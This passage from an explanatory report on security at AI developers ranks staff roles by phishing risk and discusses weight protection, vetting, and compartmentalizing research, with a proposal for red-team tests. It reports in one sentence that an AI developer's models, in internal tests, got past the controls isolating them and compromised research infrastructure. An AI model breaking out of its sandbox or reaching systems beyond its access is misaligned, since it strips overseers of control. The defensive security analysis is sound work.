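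The known attacks can't supply the missing compliance rates, because reports rarely include both how many employees received a deceptive message and how many complied. Some campaigns were also too small to give a reliable rate.

AI researchers might be better than average at spotting AI-written messages, since they know what the models can do. They might also be worse, because strangers often write to them about papers, jobs and collaborations. Phishing tests elsewhere mostly found technical staff to be about average, so an AI developer shouldn't assume that expertise protects anyone.

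Like other employers, an AI developer should start with its company-wide submission rate. It could let an outside auditor check the tests and publish only whether the company ran them, what share of staff they covered, and whether it fixed the problems they exposed. That would give the public useful information without identifying the weakest team.

### An illustrative ranking of six roles

Without those rates, the scoring formula used for other employers would seem more precise than it is. The ranking below is instead based on what each role can reach, how many people an attacker has to deceive and how often the role deals with strangers. It assumes a developer that keeps its weights secret and has ordinary controls. The order could differ at a real company.

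| Rank | Role | Reason for its place | What would change its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help desk and login administrators | One mistake can give away almost any other role's account | Lower if powerful accounts need in-person recovery |
| 2 | Infrastructure engineers who can copy weights | They can reach an asset that the company can't recover | Lower if copying needs a second person and transfers are slow |
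| 3 | Engineers who can change safety settings | One change can affect every user of a model | Lower if software blocks unapproved changes |
| 4 | Researchers with broad code access | There are many of them, and one account can reveal many methods | Higher if they can also copy weights |
| 5 | Outside testers and contractors | They may use unreleased models or read customer data on computers the developer doesn't control | Higher if their accounts are exempt from filters |
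| 6 | Recruiters and executive assistants | They usually reach valuable systems only through other people | Higher if an assistant can approve access |

The help desk ranks first for the same reason it does at other employers. If the developer resets an infrastructure engineer's login only after seeing that engineer in person, the help desk could rank below the researchers.

Infrastructure engineers and researchers are the hardest roles to rank against each other. The model weights may be the most valuable single file in the company, but only a few people should be able to copy them. Hundreds of researchers may be able to read the code, and an attacker needs only one of their accounts. A criminal without many computers might prefer customer data to weights or code. A government that can already train large models may care most about methods.

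Ranking safety engineers third also reflects a judgment about harm. Fewer attackers may target them, because an attacker doesn't profit directly from changing a filter. But the change harms people outside the company, so a developer that counted only its own losses would rank this role too low.

The ranking would be different for a developer that publishes its weights, because attackers have no reason to steal a file that anyone can download. The engineers who publish new versions would rank higher, because an attacker could use their accounts to release an altered model. Unreleased models and training methods would still need protection.

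Job titles are as unreliable a guide to access at an AI developer as they are elsewhere. An infrastructure engineer may be able to restart a training computer but not read its storage, while a researcher may still have permission to copy model weights after a project has ended.

### From RAND's report to today's controls

The standard reference on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the RAND Corporation in 2024. It sets out five security levels. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and a developer at level 5 can stop the most capable governments even when they make theft a top priority. RAND's recommendations include keeping copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access.

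Anthropic adopted controls of this kind in May 2025, when it introduced stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4. It said that access to the model's weights required authorization from two people and that it limited how fast data could leave the systems holding them.

A second approver helps much less if many people can copy the weights. In the next table, an attacker sends each of them one deceptive message, and each person independently has a 5 percent chance of giving up a usable account. The 5 percent and the team sizes are invented.

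| People who can copy the weights | Chance of getting at least one account | Chance of getting at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 87% | 60% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% |

With 40 people, the attacker still has a better-than-even chance of getting both accounts needed. Cutting the group to ten reduces that chance to 9 percent. The benefit depends on the help desk refusing to reset two of the engineers' logins for the same caller. Phishing-resistant sign-in would reduce all four figures.

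Limiting data transfer speeds gives the security team more time to detect a theft after a deception has succeeded. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. At one gigabyte per second, a thief could copy it in 17 minutes. At ten megabytes per second, it would take about 28 hours, and the team would have a good chance of noticing. Speed limits help protect weights because the files are so large, but the code for a new training method might fit in an email, so no practical limit would protect it.

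Anthropic has continued to include sections on weight security in its risk reports. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company acknowledged that its measures were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or advanced government-backed hackers, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Outside assessments are consistent with this. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that both companies were at or just below RAND's level 3.

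Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at level 3. That is a serious weakness for companies that hostile governments already target. But one overall level doesn't show whether the main problem is employees, software or suppliers. A company could raise its level by securing its data centers and still have a help desk that attackers can trick into giving them access to engineers' accounts.

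### Former spies, closed rooms and stricter vetting

Developers have also hired people who know how governments recruit and deceive insiders. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and a former FBI official became its head of corporate security in August 2025. Anthropic has hired people from the US intelligence community to monitor its own staff in "internal risk" roles. The Financial Times reported these details, which Constantin (2026) summarizes in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

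OpenAI separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Such barriers make it harder to plant a microphone or look over someone's shoulder, but a caller can still ask the help desk for a new password.

Anthropic says it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. It has also told investors that people have applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expects more to do so. Vetting can catch some of these applicants. Former intelligence officers may be better at recognizing a slow approach by a foreign government, in which a friendly contact asks for small favors before asking for secrets. There is no public evidence of how much these officers help.

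OpenAI began a broader effort in August 2026, when the executive leading it moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. A better measure of progress would be whether fewer people can read sensitive code, which the number of engineers doesn't show.

Some of the pressure may have to come from governments. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that developers could do much more and that the law should make them. OpenAI's own *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers to secure their systems. A legal requirement would also put careful developers at less of a competitive disadvantage to careless ones.

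### Closed compartments or open research

A developer could divide its research into compartments, so that people working on one project can't read another project's code or documents. An attacker who deceived a researcher would then get a small part of the company's knowledge instead of most of it. In the 2023 OpenAI breach, for example, the intruder reached the discussion forum but not the systems holding the company's code.

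*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers interviewed after the recording-device case favored tighter limits on what employees can access. Compartmentalizing internal systems also limits how far an intruder or the developer's own AI agents can go. The agents are a concern because, during internal tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised part of the company's research infrastructure.

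The case for secrecy is especially strong for a few results. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that both companies are restricting access to research on weaknesses in cryptography. A reader who learned a method from this research could misuse it without stealing any weights.

The usual argument against compartments is that they slow research. Rosen accepts that restricting employees' access could delay new models. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. Researchers also need to see a colleague's code to reuse it or spot a mistake in it.

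If 500 researchers each made ten access requests a year and lost an hour on each, the company would lose 5,000 hours, or nearly three full-time jobs, which is manageable for a company with that many researchers. The larger loss, which no one can measure, may be the ideas that researchers never have because they couldn't see the relevant work.

Safety review is a stronger reason for openness. A team can make its model look safer than it is, deliberately or not, and outsiders can't find the error if they can't see the evidence. In a trial risk report, Anthropic (2025) withheld some text from the public but shared it with its internal review team, other technical employees and METR, an outside evaluator. It asked the internal team and METR whether the redactions were appropriate. Strict limits on access could have left that judgment to the people whose work was under review.

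Secrecy can also protect managers from embarrassment. If a project's leader decides who may see its test results, the leader can turn away a critic and cite security as the reason. Someone outside the project should therefore handle requests from safety reviewers, and a refusal should go to a senior person who does not depend on the project's success.

The company can avoid much of this conflict by granting permission to read, copy and change separately. A safety reviewer needs to read test results, question the model and see which filters are active, but rarely needs to copy the weights or turn a filter off. The company can limit those last two permissions to a handful of people without hindering research much, and give many more people read access.

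Training methods are harder to protect, because reading one can be enough to steal it. The company could keep most code open to its researchers and restrict only the few methods that would save a rival the most time. Reviewers could get access to those methods for a fixed period, with a record of what they opened. A reviewer with access to every restricted method becomes a valuable target, so the reviewer's account should be read-only and have the same login and recovery rules as an infrastructure engineer's.

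Developers can test how much access to restrict. They could restrict access to one group of projects for three months, leave a similar group open, and compare how long the work takes, how many access requests fail and how many errors outside reviewers find. A red team (employees or contractors authorized to imitate attackers) could start with one ordinary researcher's account in each group and record how much they can reach in a day. If the restricted projects lose little time and the red team reaches far less there, the company can restrict more projects. If reviewers start missing errors, the company should give them more access before it restricts anything else.
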